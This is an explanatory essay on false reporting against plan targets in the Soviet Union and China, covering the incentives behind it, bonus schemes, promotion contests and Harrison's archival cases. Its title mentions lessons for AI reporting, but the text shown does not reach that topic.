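# False Reporting Against Plan Targets in the Soviet Union and China, and Its Lessons for AI Reporting

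## What false plan reporting is, and the Soviet and Chinese systems that produced it

False plan reporting is telling a higher authority that a factory, farm, district or office has met its target when it has not. It was common in the Soviet economy, where managers answered to the state for output quotas. It continues in China, where local officials answer for figures on growth, tax revenue, public order and much else. In April 2024 Kang, the head of China's National Bureau of Statistics, told the national legislature that statistical fraud still occurred in some places and departments and that the penalties for it were too light (康, 2024, *关于《中华人民共和国统计法（修正草案）》的说明*).

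Soviet managers' reports of plan fulfilment sometimes included fictitious goods, known as *pripiski*, or "add-ons", from the verb *pripisyvat'*, "to add on". Harrison (2010) describes the practice in *Forging Success*, using Soviet court and party archives. If a factory with a monthly plan of 100 units makes 97 and the director reports 100, the three units that do not exist are pripiski. The frauds that reached investigators were larger on average. Where the files give a percentage, they averaged 25 percent of the plan in court cases and 22 percent in party investigations. But emigrants from the Soviet Union told interviewers that small padding was common and large padding rare and dangerous, so the factory example is probably closer to everyday practice than the archive cases are.

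The Chinese term is *tongji zaojia*, statistical fraud. The Chinese equivalent of the 97-unit factory is a county whose economy misses its growth target but whose leaders report the target figure anyway. The National People's Congress' *Statistics Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2024)* (2024) forbids leading officials to alter data that statisticians have lawfully collected, to make anyone fabricate data, or to tell subordinates, openly or by hint, to submit false data, so a leader can break the law without personally changing any figures. The full Chinese text, 全国人大常委会's *中华人民共和国统计法* (2024), prescribes disciplinary action for leaders who do these things or who fail to notice serious distortion in their own jurisdiction. Criminal liability applies only if the conduct is a crime under other law.

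### Lies, shoddy goods, distorted effort and mistakes

A report of "100 units" can mislead in several ways, and it matters which one is at work, because the remedies differ.

The simplest form of false reporting is an outright lie, such as making 97 units and reporting 100. Harrison stresses how crude these lies were. A buyer could see that the goods had not arrived, and a court could verify this without needing an engineer to assess subtle differences in quality.

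If the factory does ship 100 units, but three of them lack parts or contain inferior material, Harrison calls this quality shading and counts it as plan fraud, since the goods are not what the plan required. A Soviet decree, which appears in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Poor Work Declared a Crime*, also made the systematic or mass production of inferior goods an offence in its own right, with a penalty of up to five years' imprisonment. In December 1960 the leaders of the city of Chelyabinsk registered 36 apartment blocks as finished in order to meet the annual housing plan. Many had no floors, plaster or heating, and some had no roofs. Harrison classes this case as quality shading, though an apartment block without a roof is closer to a missing unit than a low-quality one.

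Distorted effort differs from false reporting because the report is true. The factory makes 100 sound units, but it chooses the easiest models and leaves the awkward spare parts unmade. The Soviet leadership knew the problem well, and in 1961 the party's Central Committee demanded that enterprises fulfil the plan "throughout the whole range of products" and not only in gross output. The IMF's *Performance Management in China* (2011) describes the same tendency among Chinese officials, who work to the targets and give everything else a lower priority. Even the best audit of the count will find nothing wrong, so only a better target helps.

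A false figure can also be an honest error. If a clerk counts a crate twice and 97 becomes 100, the report looks identical to the director's lie, and the two differ only in intent. The Central Committee recognised this difficulty in the same 1961 letter, which survives in English as the CIA's *CC/CPSU Letter and Accompanying Resolution Concerning the Eradication of Fraud* (1961). The Committee told party organisations to examine each case and distinguish "premeditated, conscious fraud" from an accidental mistake, but the distinction is hard to draw in practice. Harrison cites Martha Lampland's research on socialist Hungary in the 1950s, where instructors used made-up placeholder numbers to teach barely numerate farmers how to keep accounts for the state. Once they had learned, some farmers began to adjust the placeholders to suit themselves, and the teaching device turned into plan fraud.

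Soviet law also treated some reports with accurate output figures as deception. In 1952 a textile factory near Vladimir met its production quota with real cloth, but it used equipment that the director had hidden from the planners. The factory's reported productivity was false because the report understated the equipment used to make the cloth.

### The Soviet chain

The Politburo, the small committee at the top of the Communist Party, set the overall priorities. Planners turned these into production quotas for each ministry and region, and the ministries and local authorities divided the quotas among factories, farms and offices. In industry, construction and transport, the quota was usually a sum in rubles at fixed plan prices. For food and timber, it was a weight or a volume. Factories, farms and offices reported their results back up the same chain, and the rewards and reputations of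 managers and officials depended largely on how their reported performance compared with the plan.

This arrangement had an obvious weakness. The local party and government officials who oversaw farm chairmen and factory directors also had to show their own superiors that plans in their territory were going smoothly. Harrison describes these officials as ready accomplices. Stalin therefore made a small group of agencies responsible for reporting the truth: planning, statistics, party discipline and the police. This worked imperfectly. In its 1961 letter, the Central Committee complained that statistical offices checked the accounts poorly and, when they discovered falsification, sometimes made concessions "to please local interests".

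Customers were the other possible check. Harrison's (2016) short encyclopaedia-style entry, *pripiski (plan fraud)*, gives the example of an enterprise whose plan calls for 100 tons of steel, and which claims 100 but delivers 70. The state purchaser is 30 tons short, and so are the steel users further down the line, who have quotas of their own to meet. All of them have a reason to expose the fraud, so the director has to bring them into it, by favours or by the threat of worse treatment next time. Soviet plan fraud therefore usually involved a collusive network of sellers, buyers, accountants and superiors, who all had to confirm the false report for it to survive.

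False reporting was a crime because state plans had the force of law, and a manager who lied about fulfilling one committed "deception of the state". In a secret decree of 16 July 1946, the Soviet government defined the practice as "criminal, anti-state", and in May 1961 it introduced a specific penalty of up to three years' imprisonment for false accounting. *Red-Collar Crime* (Los 1987), a study of offences by the communist elite, puts crimes against the central plan in their own category, separate from top-level corruption.

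If the plan was law, missing it was also a breach, so a director who honestly reported a shortfall was admitting to one. Most managers belonged to the Communist Party, and a court could not try a party member until the party had expelled him. A case therefore had to pass through the party's own investigators before it could reach court.

### The Chinese chain

China had a Soviet-style planned economy during the Great Leap Forward at the end of the 1950s, when officials sent their superiors wildly inflated harvest reports. The present system took shape later, alongside the market reforms. Targets pass from the centre to the provinces, then to cities, counties and townships, and officials often raise them along the way. In December 2025 Xi Jinping, the party's leader, demanded serious accountability for this practice.

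Edin's *State Capacity and Local Agent Control in China* shows how this worked at the bottom of the chain. It draws on fieldwork between 1996 and 1999 in twelve counties on the prosperous coast, with about 150 interviews. In every area Edin visited, the township's party secretary and government head signed performance contracts with the county, pledging to reach stated targets and taking personal responsibility for them. One Shandong township's contract for 1997 set industrial output at 700 million yuan, sales at 830 million and profit at 54 million. It also named two construction projects, one of them a plant to make 8,000 tons of fire-resistant brick. The county had taken these numbers from its own annual plan, so the township head was in effect responsible for part of the county's target.

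Soft targets mattered least, while hard targets, which were mostly economic, affected bonuses and political rewards. Targets with "veto power" (*yipiao foujue*) mattered most, because failing one cancelled out every other achievement of the year. Family planning and social order were veto targets nationwide, and counties could add their own. In one Zhejiang county, a township failed on social order if an embezzlement case exceeded 200,000 yuan, if violence caused a death, or if more than 50 people gathered to demonstrate. Officials therefore had a reason to report a crowd of 55 as 50 or fewer.

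At the end of the year the county added up the scores and ranked its townships. Zhao (2016), writing for a research centre under China's cabinet, also describes how assignments were converted into scores, and how large numbers of inspectors visited townships at the end of each season and year.

It is less clear how far up this evaluation of leaders goes, although the upper levels certainly receive targets. *Reassessing the Performance Evaluation System in the Xi Jinping Era* (Wang 2018) found that city governments in Hubei province evaluated their counties in a comparable way, but could not establish that provinces systematically evaluate cities or that the centre systematically evaluates provinces.

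Until about 2012, growth was the figure that mattered most. Xinhua's *China shifts away from GRP-obsessed assessments* (2013) acknowledges that the central government had traditionally assessed local authorities mainly through economic indices such as gross regional product, the local counterpart of GDP. In December 2013, a year into Xi's leadership, the party's Organization Department announced that regional product and its growth rate should no longer be "the only main indices". It banned rankings based on these figures, told evaluators to weigh government debt and environmental protection, and exempted some poor and ecologically fragile counties from growth assessment.

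The wording left growth as one main index among several, and local scoring roughly followed it. Wang obtained the scoring rules that Gong'an, a county in Hubei, applied to its townships. Economic development fell from 60 percent of the weight in 2014 to 49 percent in 2015 and 42 percent in 2016, but was still the largest single item. Party-building, which includes anti-corruption work, rose from 15 to 27 percent. The veto targets had softened as well. One county failed its clean-government target in 2012 and lost its provincial award, yet its party secretary and county head still received 40,000 yuan each. Wang worked mainly with one county in each of four provinces, so the direction of change is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

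Wang also found that local governments had begun to quantify nearly everything. In Gong'an, leading officials lost half a point each time inspectors caught them drinking at lunch on a workday. Wang may be right that this system is more balanced, but it also creates more figures that somebody has an interest in misreporting.

Researchers dispute whether good growth figures win promotions. In what economists call the "promotion tournament" theory, superiors offer higher office as a prize, and local leaders compete for it by raising growth. Qiao (乔, 2013), in *我国官员晋升锦标赛机制*, tested several candidate criteria and found that only economic growth qualified, with a significant positive effect on an official's chance of promotion. Mei and Zhai (梅 and 翟, 2018), in *“政绩出官”可持续吗*, point to several studies that found no systematic effect, which they regard as potentially fatal to the theory. The dispute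 matters somewhat less for false reporting, because an official who believes that the figure counts, and who has signed a contract with the figure in it, has a motive to inflate it even if the belief is mistaken.

### Who reports and who is short

In both countries, superiors have judged people by figures those people supplied themselves. The IMF noted in 2011 that China left local agencies to monitor targets, which encouraged them to inflate growth and helped explain why the provinces' GDP figures added up to more than the national total. In a January 2026 speech included in his *树立和践行正确政绩观*, Xi Jinping warned of a vicious circle in which figures get officials promoted and officials make up the figures.

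The Soviet and Chinese systems differ mainly in whether a buyer depends on the reported output. A Soviet factory supplied recipients who needed its deliveries to meet their own plans, so three missing units disrupted someone else's work, and a director who reported them as made had to get the buyer to go along. Most Chinese firms sell in markets and depend on their customers to survive. False reports there come from local officials competing for promotion, who often inflate a total for a whole territory, such as a county's growth. No buyer needs the missing percentage point of growth, so the official can often manage with the cooperation of the subordinates who fill in the forms, and perhaps of a superior whose own total looks better as a result.

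## Why rewards for meeting a target produce false reports

A Soviet director who made 97 units against a plan of 100 had a strong reason to report 100, because the state paid the bonus for reaching the plan and nothing for coming close. In 1957 the economist Joseph Berliner, drawing on interviews with Soviet emigrants, reported that a director whose monthly output fell one percentage point short lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of basic salary, and in individual cases up to 200 percent. Harrison, who cites these figures, adds that the rest of the management team shared in the gains, so an honest report of 99 percent cost the director's colleagues money too.

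Economists use the term "cliff" for a pay schedule that gives no bonus until the target is met. Suppose a director earns 1,000 rubles a month, with a 300-ruble bonus for meeting the plan, and the factory has produced 99 percent of it. Reporting 100 percent earns the bonus. If the chance of detection is 5 percent, the lie costs, on average, one-twentieth of the penalty. Lying therefore pays unless the penalty, including repayment of the bonus, exceeds 300 ÷ 0.05 = 6,000 rubles, or six months' salary. With a bonus of 200 percent of salary, the penalty would have to exceed 40,000 rubles. The 5 percent is an assumption, since nobody knows the true rate, but Harrison judges that detection was rare and punishment usually light.

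If the state instead paid 3 rubles for every percentage point of the plan fulfilled, the same director would gain only 3 rubles by reporting 100 percent instead of 99, and any penalty above 60 rubles would make the lie unprofitable on average. Both schemes pay 300 rubles for a fulfilled plan, but the all-or-nothing bonus makes the last point worth a hundred times as much. It gives the largest reward for a very small lie, the kind outsiders are least likely to notice.

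### Production and deception as substitutes

The cliff explains why a director who has already fallen short might lie. Harrison goes further and treats deception as one way a manager can meet the quota in the first place. In this model, managers divide a fixed stock of resources between making goods and faking them, and each activity gets harder the more they do of it.

Suppose a factory's plan is 100 units. The first real unit costs one ruble to make, and each one after it costs a ruble more because the factory has to pay overtime and hunt for scarce materials, so the hundredth costs 100 rubles. The first fake unit costs 19 rubles, and each one after it costs 19 more because a bigger lie needs more accomplices. The cheapest way to report 100 units is to make 95 and invent five. Making the last five would cost 490 rubles, while faking them costs 285. Faking a sixth would cost 114 rubles and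 save only the 95 rubles needed to make the 95th real unit, so the manager stops at five.

Changing the numbers gives Harrison's other results:

- If the planners raise the quota to 120, the manager makes 114 units and fakes six, so real output and lying both go up.
- If a supply failure doubles the cost of real units, production drops to 91 and the manager fakes nine.
- If the government doubles the cost of lying, for example through heavier penalties or rewards for informers, the number of fakes falls from five to two.

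Harrison concludes from the model that all managers lie to some extent and that complete honesty is never the best choice. This conclusion holds only if the first fictitious unit costs the director little. If it cost more than 100 rubles, because the director was ashamed to lie at all or feared prison for any falsification, the cheapest course would be to make all 100 units. Harrison has some evidence on this point from experiments by the psychologists Nina Mazar and Dan Ariely, who concluded that most people are comfortable bending the truth a little in their own favour and feel real psychological discomfort only when they cross into major fabrication.

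Harrison acknowledges that the model cannot explain why Soviet plan fraud came in waves, with no obvious trigger in economic conditions. Harrison suggests that managers, unsure what they could get away with, watched and copied one another. If so, a manager's incentive to lie depended partly on how many others were already lying.

### The ratchet effect

Planners tend to set next year's target partly from this year's result, so reported success makes the next target harder. This is called the ratchet effect. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled it as a problem over many periods, in which the enterprise weighs a higher reward now against harder targets later.

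A manager whose factory has a plan of 100 units and a true capacity of 110 has a reason to hold back. Reporting 110 earns the manager something extra this year, but the factory may have to produce 110 every year afterwards. A manager who makes 97 units and reports 110 is in greater danger, because the next year's target could be 110 when the factory can make only 97.

Managers who think ahead should therefore report 100 percent or very slightly more, whether or not they are honest. Harrison checked this prediction against party investigators' files. In the 16 cases of false reporting with a recorded percentage, the lowest claim was 100 percent and the median was 100.9, even though the state paid generously for exceeding the plan.

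That is a good fit, but the sample is small and the ratchet is not the only possible explanation. The bonus cliff is enough to explain why nobody lied to report 98 percent. The lack of claims like 110 percent could come from fear of a higher target next year, or from the difficulty of covering up a larger lie. Sixteen cases are too few to separate these two explanations, and both probably contributed.

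Bhaskar (2014) notes that the problem also arises in capitalist firms, for example when a firm installs new equipment and has yet to learn what to expect from it. Workers who go fast at that stage may only be given a higher standard. However, raising targets after a good year does not always make them harder to reach. In nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2022), in *The Ratchet Effect*, found that good performance led to higher targets, but that managers then found the new targets easier to reach. The pattern was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible. Soviet planners could not easily make such commitments, since they could always change the plan.

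### A bonus formula that rewards honest forecasts

Soviet planners knew that managers sought easier targets by understating what their factories could produce. In 1971 they began to introduce a bonus system meant to stop this, and Weitzman's *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976) explains its logic. The planners first give the enterprise a tentative target and bonus. The enterprise then chooses its own target, higher or lower, and the planned bonus rises or falls with it. At the end of the period, the planners adjust the bonus for any difference between the chosen target and actual output.

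Write t for the tentative target, B for the tentative bonus, f for the target the manager chooses (in effect a forecast) and y for actual output. The rules are:

- Planned bonus = B + β(f − t)
- If output reaches the forecast, final bonus = planned bonus + α(y − f)
- If output falls short, final bonus = planned bonus − γ(f − y)

The system works if 0 < α < β < γ. The manager earns β for each unit promised and delivered, and a smaller amount, α, for each unit delivered beyond the promise. Each unit promised but not delivered costs the manager γ, which is more than the β earned by promising it. Soviet rules required γ to be at least 30 percent above β, and α at least 30 percent below it.

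Suppose α = 0.2, β = 0.3 and γ = 0.4, and the manager knows that the factory can make exactly 100 units. We can set the tentative target and bonus at zero, since they don't affect which forecast is best.

| Forecast | Actual output | Planned bonus | Adjustment | Bonus paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | 27 | +2 | 29 |
| 100 | 100 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 110 | 100 | 33 | −4 | 29 |

An honest forecast earns the manager the largest bonus. Under the old system the manager would have pleaded for a target of 90, but under this one doing so would reduce the bonus by a point.

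Real managers don't know their output in advance. Weitzman showed that their best forecast is the level that output has a probability of (γ − β)/(γ − α) of reaching. With the numbers above, this probability is 0.1/0.2, or one half, so the manager should forecast the median outcome, the level that output is equally likely to exceed or miss. If the planners raised γ to 0.8, the probability would rise to 0.5/0.6, or about 83 percent, and managers would make more cautious forecasts. That might suit a supplier of basic materials, where an unexpected shortage disrupts many other factories.

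Weitzman called the scheme a clever innovation but was cautious about how much it solved. Planners were supposed to fix the numbers for five years at a time, which weakened the ratchet effect, but a manager could still expect a harder target after that. Some enterprises also reportedly had trouble understanding the procedure. Miller and Murrell (1984) later raised a deeper objection in *The Applicability of Information-Revealing Incentive Schemes in Economic Organizations*. They argued that only one bonus function produces an efficient outcome, and that it also fixes how much each manager earns. If planners also care about the distribution of income, no optimal bonus function exists.

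For false reporting, though, the model's main weakness is Weitzman's assumption that y is what the factory really produced. If the manager also supplies that number, the scheme fails. A manager with a capacity of 100 can forecast 110, make 100, report 110, and collect a bonus of 33 instead of 30. Forecasting and reporting 150 would bring 45. The formula puts no ceiling on these numbers, so the only limits are the risk of detection and the fear of a harder target later.

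Even a manager who forecasts honestly can be tempted to report output falsely. Suppose the forecast is 100 and a breakdown cuts output to 95. An honest report earns a bonus of 28, and a false report of 100 earns 30, so each missing unit the manager hides is worth 0.4. The heavy penalty for falling short of the forecast discourages inflated forecasts, but it also rewards hiding a shortfall. The temptation is still much weaker than under a bonus that is lost entirely when the target is missed, where hiding those five units would save all 30. The scheme encourages honest forecasts, but someone else still has to check the results.

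### Promotion contests in China

Chinese officials compete for promotion, which is harder to divide than a bonus because a province has few senior posts to fill. *Target Setting in Tournaments* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) measures how much officials raise growth targets as they pass them down to lower levels of government. In most five-year plans since the 1990s, nearly every province set its target above the national one, typically by 10 to 30 percent. In annual plans from 2004 to 2015, cities added another two to three percentage points to the provincial figure. In the 2000s, city targets were about four to six points above the central target, so a national goal of 8 percent could become 12 to 14 percent for a city.

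*Taming Cycles* (Chang, Wang and Xiong, 2025) gives two common-sense reasons why targets are higher at lower levels of government. A higher local target gives leaders a buffer in case some subordinates fall short, and it pushes subordinates to do more. Li and colleagues offer a more formal explanation based on the number of competitors. China has 31 provincial units, an average province has ten or eleven cities, and a city has eight or nine counties. In a contest among equals, a provincial leader has about a 3 percent chance of winning and a city leader about 10 percent. People with better odds will put up with harsher demands before they give up, so superiors can set higher targets at lower levels. Their paper also found that provinces with more cities tended to set lower targets, which supports this explanation.

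Chang and colleagues also found that local governments raised their targets quickly in booms and lowered them slowly in slowdowns, so the targets became harder to reach as Chinese growth slowed after 2010. Leaders who were falling short increased investment as well as falsifying figures. When a province was one percentage point below its target, its infrastructure investment rose by about 0.4 percent of GDP. Chang and colleagues estimate that overambitious targets added 14 percent of GDP to local government debt between 2011 and 2019. These leaders seem to have responded much like Harrison's manager, who meets a higher quota with more production and more deception, although much of what they produced was roads and buildings of doubtful value.

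Either response makes the growth figure less informative. From 2002 to 2008, each extra percentage point of provincial GDP growth was associated with about 0.9 points higher growth in retail sales. Chang and colleagues found no reliable relationship between the two from 2011 to 2019.

#### Does growth win promotion?

Li and Zhou's classic study, *Political turnover and economic performance* (2005), followed top Chinese provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995 and found that those with better economic performance were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim found a similar link for 1993 to 2009 in *Complementary Roles of Connections and Performance in Political Selection in China*, but it was stronger for provincial leaders who had once worked alongside top politicians.

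The evidence for cities is much less reliable. Wiebe (2021), in *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China*, re-ran the main studies that claimed to find that city leaders were promoted for economic growth, and concluded that their results came from data errors or disappeared after reasonable changes to the statistical method. One of the papers re-examined was *Target Setting in Tournaments*, whose model assumes that leaders are promoted for growth. County leaders may be different, since the same research project found some evidence that growth helped them get promoted. The findings for cities are still disputed, because Yi, in *Political Structure and Balance of Power*, collected the careers of 536 city party secretaries and 583 mayors and found that secretaries with faster growth had better chances of promotion.

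The evidence supports the promotion contest reasonably well for provincial leaders in the 1980s and 1990s. For city leaders, I think the question is still open and that it is too strong to claim that growth decides their careers.

#### Choosing officials by figures they report themselves

Even if superiors sincerely try to promote the best performers, they may fail because they are judging by false figures. Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang tested this in *The limits of meritocracy* (2019) using birth control, one of the nationwide veto targets. Mayors reported birth figures to the province, which decided on their promotion. Years later, researchers could estimate the real number of births from census records, which gave them a second measure of each mayor's performance that the province did not have at the time.

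Among mayors who reported meeting the target, the reported figure predicted promotion. Lowering reported births minus deaths by one per 1,000 people raised a mayor's chance of promotion by 1.7 percentage points, or about 13 percent of the average chance. A 10 percent increase in local GDP had the same effect. The census figure did not predict promotion. Provinces were apparently rewarding good reports, and the mayors they promoted were no better at limiting births than those they passed over.

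These results are suggestive, not conclusive. The 1.7-point effect is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a weak standard. Births reconstructed from a census are also bound to be noisy, and noisy measures tend to show no effect. Suárez Serrato and colleagues checked for errors from migration and measurement, and the census result stayed close to zero.

They also looked at years in which mayors could expect the central government to check the figures with a census or fertility survey. In those years, the gap between real and reported births shrank by about 0.3 per 1,000, mostly because real births fell. The reports hardly changed. Mayors seem to have lowered births to bring them closer to their claims, as one would expect from Harrison's model when lying becomes more dangerous. Reported GDP was also higher in the audit years. The mayors may have worked harder on the economy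 to compensate, or they may have shifted their exaggeration to GDP because nobody was auditing it.

According to the paper's model, the audits didn't solve the problem because a governor can dismiss a mayor only with proof. Proof is certain to emerge if the exaggeration is huge, but may not if it is modest, so all mayors with a realistic hope of promotion exaggerate modestly. The weakest mayors tell the truth, because they could win only with a huge exaggeration, which would be caught. As the figures become harder to verify, promotion becomes a matter of chance and the promoted mayor's ability moves closer to the average.

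### Performance pay in private firms

Managers in market economies also seem to respond to these incentives. In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers surveyed firms in 54 countries about economic crime, and Harrison obtained the unpublished figures on executive pay. Accounting fraud had occurred at 6.6 percent of the 499 firms whose senior executives had no performance-related pay, 10.5 percent of the 1,805 firms where such pay made up to half of the total, and 15.5 percent of the 310 firms where it made up more than half.

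This correlation could have other causes. Firms that pay mostly for performance may be larger, work in riskier industries or look harder for fraud, and a survey can count only the fraud that firms have noticed and are willing to admit. Bad business conditions look like a weak explanation for the fraud, since 11.7 percent of firms with falling sales reported it, against 10.9 percent of the others. That small difference also fits poorly with Harrison's own model, in which a manager hit by a bad year lies more.

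## How Soviet managers padded their output reports

The most detailed evidence of how Soviet managers made up for their shortfalls comes from two sets of once-secret files, which Harrison read on microfilm at the Hoover Institution.

One set of records covers criminal trials. Soviet courts held 160 trials in the nine months after the secret decree of July 1946 against pripiski (padding output reports). The republics' justice ministries summarised 59 of them in their required monthly reports to Moscow, usually in a few lines each. The other set comes from the party's control commission, which investigated misconduct by party members. In the late 1950s it received more than 10,000 petitions a year and looked into about 1,000. Its files for 1943 to 1962 contain only 101 investigations of plan fraud, and investigators upheld the complaint in 88 of them.

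Neither set is a random sample. Russia's ministry described only a quarter of its 121 trials, probably the more serious or complicated ones. Nobody knows how the commission chose which complaints to pursue, and in 1961 it told a party congress about cases that are missing from its files. Its cases also came mainly from places near Moscow. The fifth of the population living closest to the capital supplied half of them, and the fifth living farthest away supplied 7 percent. In an earlier version of the study, Harrison suggests that someone in Yaroslavl, 250 kilometres from Moscow, might think it worth posting a complaint to the capital, while someone in Yakutsk, 4,900 kilometres away, would not.

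The averages of 25 and 22 percent of the plan come from just 10 trials and 29 party cases. The medians were lower, at 22 and 16 percent. The average loss to the state was about 124,000 rubles in the trials and 1.7 million in the party cases. At the time, the average public employee earned between 570 and 1,000 rubles a month.

Small frauds hardly appear in either set, although emigrants described them as routine. Harrison estimates how many are missing by applying a ratio from surveys of scientists, in which 2 percent admitted to fabricating data and 34 percent, 17 times as many, admitted to lesser malpractice. Suppose Soviet managers committed 60 major frauds and, by the same ratio, 1,020 minor ones. If 20 of the major frauds reached the files, and only one reported case in twenty was minor, the files would contain about one minor fraud. Soviet managers may not have cheated in the same proportions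 as scientists, so the exact share of minor frauds that reached the files is uncertain. Even if it were ten times higher, nearly all minor frauds would be missing.

### Four ways to meet the plan

Harrison sorts the party cases by what the manager did about a shortfall and who shared the risk.

| Class | How the manager met the plan | Cases | Share in agriculture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reserves | Used workers, machines or land concealed from the planners | 5 | 20% |
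| Borrowed output | Reported unfinished goods as finished, and finished them later | 21 | 0% |
| Simple fraud | Reported missing or inferior goods, with no intention of putting them right | 15 | 20% |
| Joint schemes | Arranged false or repeated sales with the buyer | 23 | 96% |

Another 31 cases lack the detail to classify, and a few cases fall into more than one class.

#### Hidden reserves

Soviet managers kept spare resources because supplies were unreliable and planners could raise a quota without warning. They had to hide these resources from the planners, who would otherwise have put them to use. The textile factory near Vladimir concealed machines, a building-materials factory near Moscow met its quota in 1953 with workers it was not supposed to have, and a cotton farm in Uzbekistan used undeclared land in 1958.

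A farm could inflate its cotton yield without inventing any cotton, by sowing more land than it declared. If it declared 100 hectares, sowed 120 and picked 240 tons, it could report 2.4 tons per hectare when the true yield was 2. The manager needed no help from outside the farm or factory, which may be why so few cases came to light. In all five that did, the manager was also guilty of something else, and an insider complained about corruption, nepotism or some other abuse.

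#### Output borrowed from next month

Tank factory no. 255 in Chelyabinsk, a centre of arms production in the Urals, reported on 31 August 1943 that it had completed its August plan, but it did not finish the August tanks until 15 September. As a result, it was 44 percent short of the September plan at the end of that month. The provincial party secretary responsible for the tank industry knew about the shortfall and told the director to make it up by 5 October. On 2 October the factory reported that it had fulfilled 100.3 percent of the September plan. It finished the September tanks on 15 October and reported no output for the first two weeks of October.

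The scheme worked only if the buyer accepted late tanks and kept quiet. Harrison thinks it failed because it looked too successful. On 6 October the minister congratulated the factory on winning third prize in a national production contest. The workers knew they had not earned it and began to grumble. The director tried to conceal both the congratulations and the month the prize was for.

Borrowing from the next month's output distorts the statistics less than it seems to. If the August shortfall was also about 44 percent, the factory made roughly a full month's worth of tanks in September, with 44 percent counted toward August and 56 percent toward September. Its reports ran two weeks ahead of its production, but the gap did not grow.

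In his earlier version, Harrison also raises the possibility that some "storming" was a cover story for borrowed output, though he leaves open how much. In storming, as Western economists often described it, Soviet factories idled early in the month and rushed to meet the plan at the end. A factory that spends two weeks finishing last month's goods will show the same pattern in its reports, even if its staff work at a steady pace.

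#### Simple fraud

A manager with no hidden reserves and no hope of catching up could lie, counting on the buyer not to notice or on having changed jobs by the time anyone did. One transport depot reported journeys its drivers never made. A prison brickworks near Moscow counted 345,500 bricks that nobody had yet graded.

The 36 unfinished apartment blocks in Chelyabinsk belong in this class because the city had no intention of finishing them. December accounted for more than half of the housing completed in each year from 1958 to 1960, and repairs to the new housing from 1958 and 1959 cost 27 million rubles. In 1959 the city executive illegally reduced its own building plan, failed to complete even the reduced plan properly, and shared out a bonus of a million rubles. The provincial party defended the people responsible, but it could not keep the residents quiet, and the press took up the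 story.

#### Joint schemes

A seller and buyer could protect themselves better by colluding. They usually did this through a non-goods transaction, in which the buyer gave the seller a receipt for goods the seller had not delivered.

In 1960 the western provinces of Ukraine owed the industrial east 607,000 tons of potatoes, and by 1 November they were 147,000 tons short. The Ukrainian government let them cover the gap with "storage certificates", which allowed a farm to sell its potatoes immediately but keep them until spring. On 12 November the leaders of Ovruch, a rural district in Zhitomir province, met the local farm managers and wrote receipts for 2,000 tons. The state procurement office paid 340 rubles a ton, and any farm that failed to deliver would have to buy its potatoes back at the retail price of 700 rubles. The farms had no potatoes to deliver in spring.

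| Transaction | Farms | Procurement office | Potatoes moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1960: office buys 2,000 tons at 340 rubles | +680,000 | −680,000 | 0 |
| Spring 1961: farms buy back 2,000 tons at 700 rubles | −1,400,000 | +1,400,000 | 0 |
| Result | −720,000 | +720,000 | 0 |

On paper, the farms had fulfilled their plan for selling potatoes, and the procurement office had bought 2,000 tons and resold them at the planned markup. The farms paid 720,000 rubles for this, and workers in eastern Ukraine did not get the potatoes.

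Harrison thinks the buy-back clause suggests that both sides in such deals often expected the farms to default. A steep penalty could also be an honest attempt to make farms deliver, so the clause alone does not prove that the Ovruch leaders knew in November that the potatoes would never arrive. But investigators found similar deals elsewhere in the province, including some for milk and butter, which makes an innocent explanation less likely.

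Managers could also pad their reports with real goods that had already been counted. In December 1958 the district of Krasnyi Kholm, north of Moscow, was about to miss its plan for 38.4 tons of dairy products. Local officials called in a dozen farm managers, who pooled their cash and sent agents to buy butter and other dairy products from shops and depots in Moscow, Leningrad and nearby towns. The farms then sold these to the state as their own produce. They lost money on every kilogram because the state paid less than the shops charged, and they obtained only 1.5 tons, about 4 percent of the plan. This butter now appeared twice in the statistics for production and twice in those for consumption, although people in the towns had less of it to eat.

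Factories occasionally did the same. In 1960 a Leningrad brewery, Red Bavaria, bought 1.7 million rubles' worth of malt from another, Stepan Razin, and sold a similar amount back. Both counted their sales towards the plan, along with some unfinished malt that they reported as finished. This added only one or two percent to their quarterly figures, but it took both just past 100 percent of the plan.

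### Why a lie needed accomplices

The butter expedition needed a good deal of help to succeed. The farms' accountants had to release the cash, so the agricultural inspectorate told them not to object. The consumer cooperative issued the agents' travel passes. Any one of the people involved could have stopped the scheme, and most could have exposed it.

The 88 party cases involved 454 people, or about five per case. Two thirds worked for the supplier, about a fifth were local party or government officials, and 8 percent were buyers. Joint schemes had the most participants, more than 12 on average. The largest, in the Zubova Poliana district of Mordovia in 1960, involved 39 farm managers, 24 officials and 13 buying agents, and covered hundreds of livestock and almost a million eggs.

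A larger ring could back up a false report more convincingly, but it also had more members who might inform on it. Suppose, for illustration, that each member independently has a 3 percent chance of informing in a given year. A ring of four then has an 89 percent chance of getting through the year without an informer, a ring of 12 has a 69 percent chance, and a ring of 76 has about a 10 percent chance. The chance falls as the ring grows at any fixed rate of informing. Harrison argues that there must have been a best size, large enough to cover the lie and small enough to keep it secret.

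Of the trials Harrison studied, 37 had one or two defendants, only six had three to five, and five had six or more. Harrison infers from this gap that rings of three to five people escaped detection best, since rings that investigators seldom caught would be scarce in the files.

This inference is weak. The three groups add up to 48 trials, not 59. If the counts of 37 and five are right, the middle group contains 17 trials and most of the gap disappears. Harrison has published the coded cases in *Soviet Plan Fraud*, so anyone can recount them. The party cases have no obvious gap either, with 39 involving one or two people, 34 involving three to five and 14 involving more.

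Harrison also reports that ring sizes in both sets fail a statistical test for a log-normal distribution, a smooth curve with a long right-hand tail. But ring sizes are whole numbers, and a sample made up largely of ones, twos and threes will fit any smooth curve badly. The number of defendants is also a poor measure of a ring's size, because prosecutors rarely charged the superiors who had helped. Medium-sized rings plausibly lasted longest, but the range of three to five is little better than a guess. In an earlier version, Harrison disclaimed any "strong conclusions" about undetected fraud.

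### Did managers cheat equally every year?

Padding exaggerated the level of Soviet output, but not necessarily its growth. In 1956 the economist Alec Nove argued that there was no reason to think managers falsified more in one year than in another. This became known as the law of "equal cheating".

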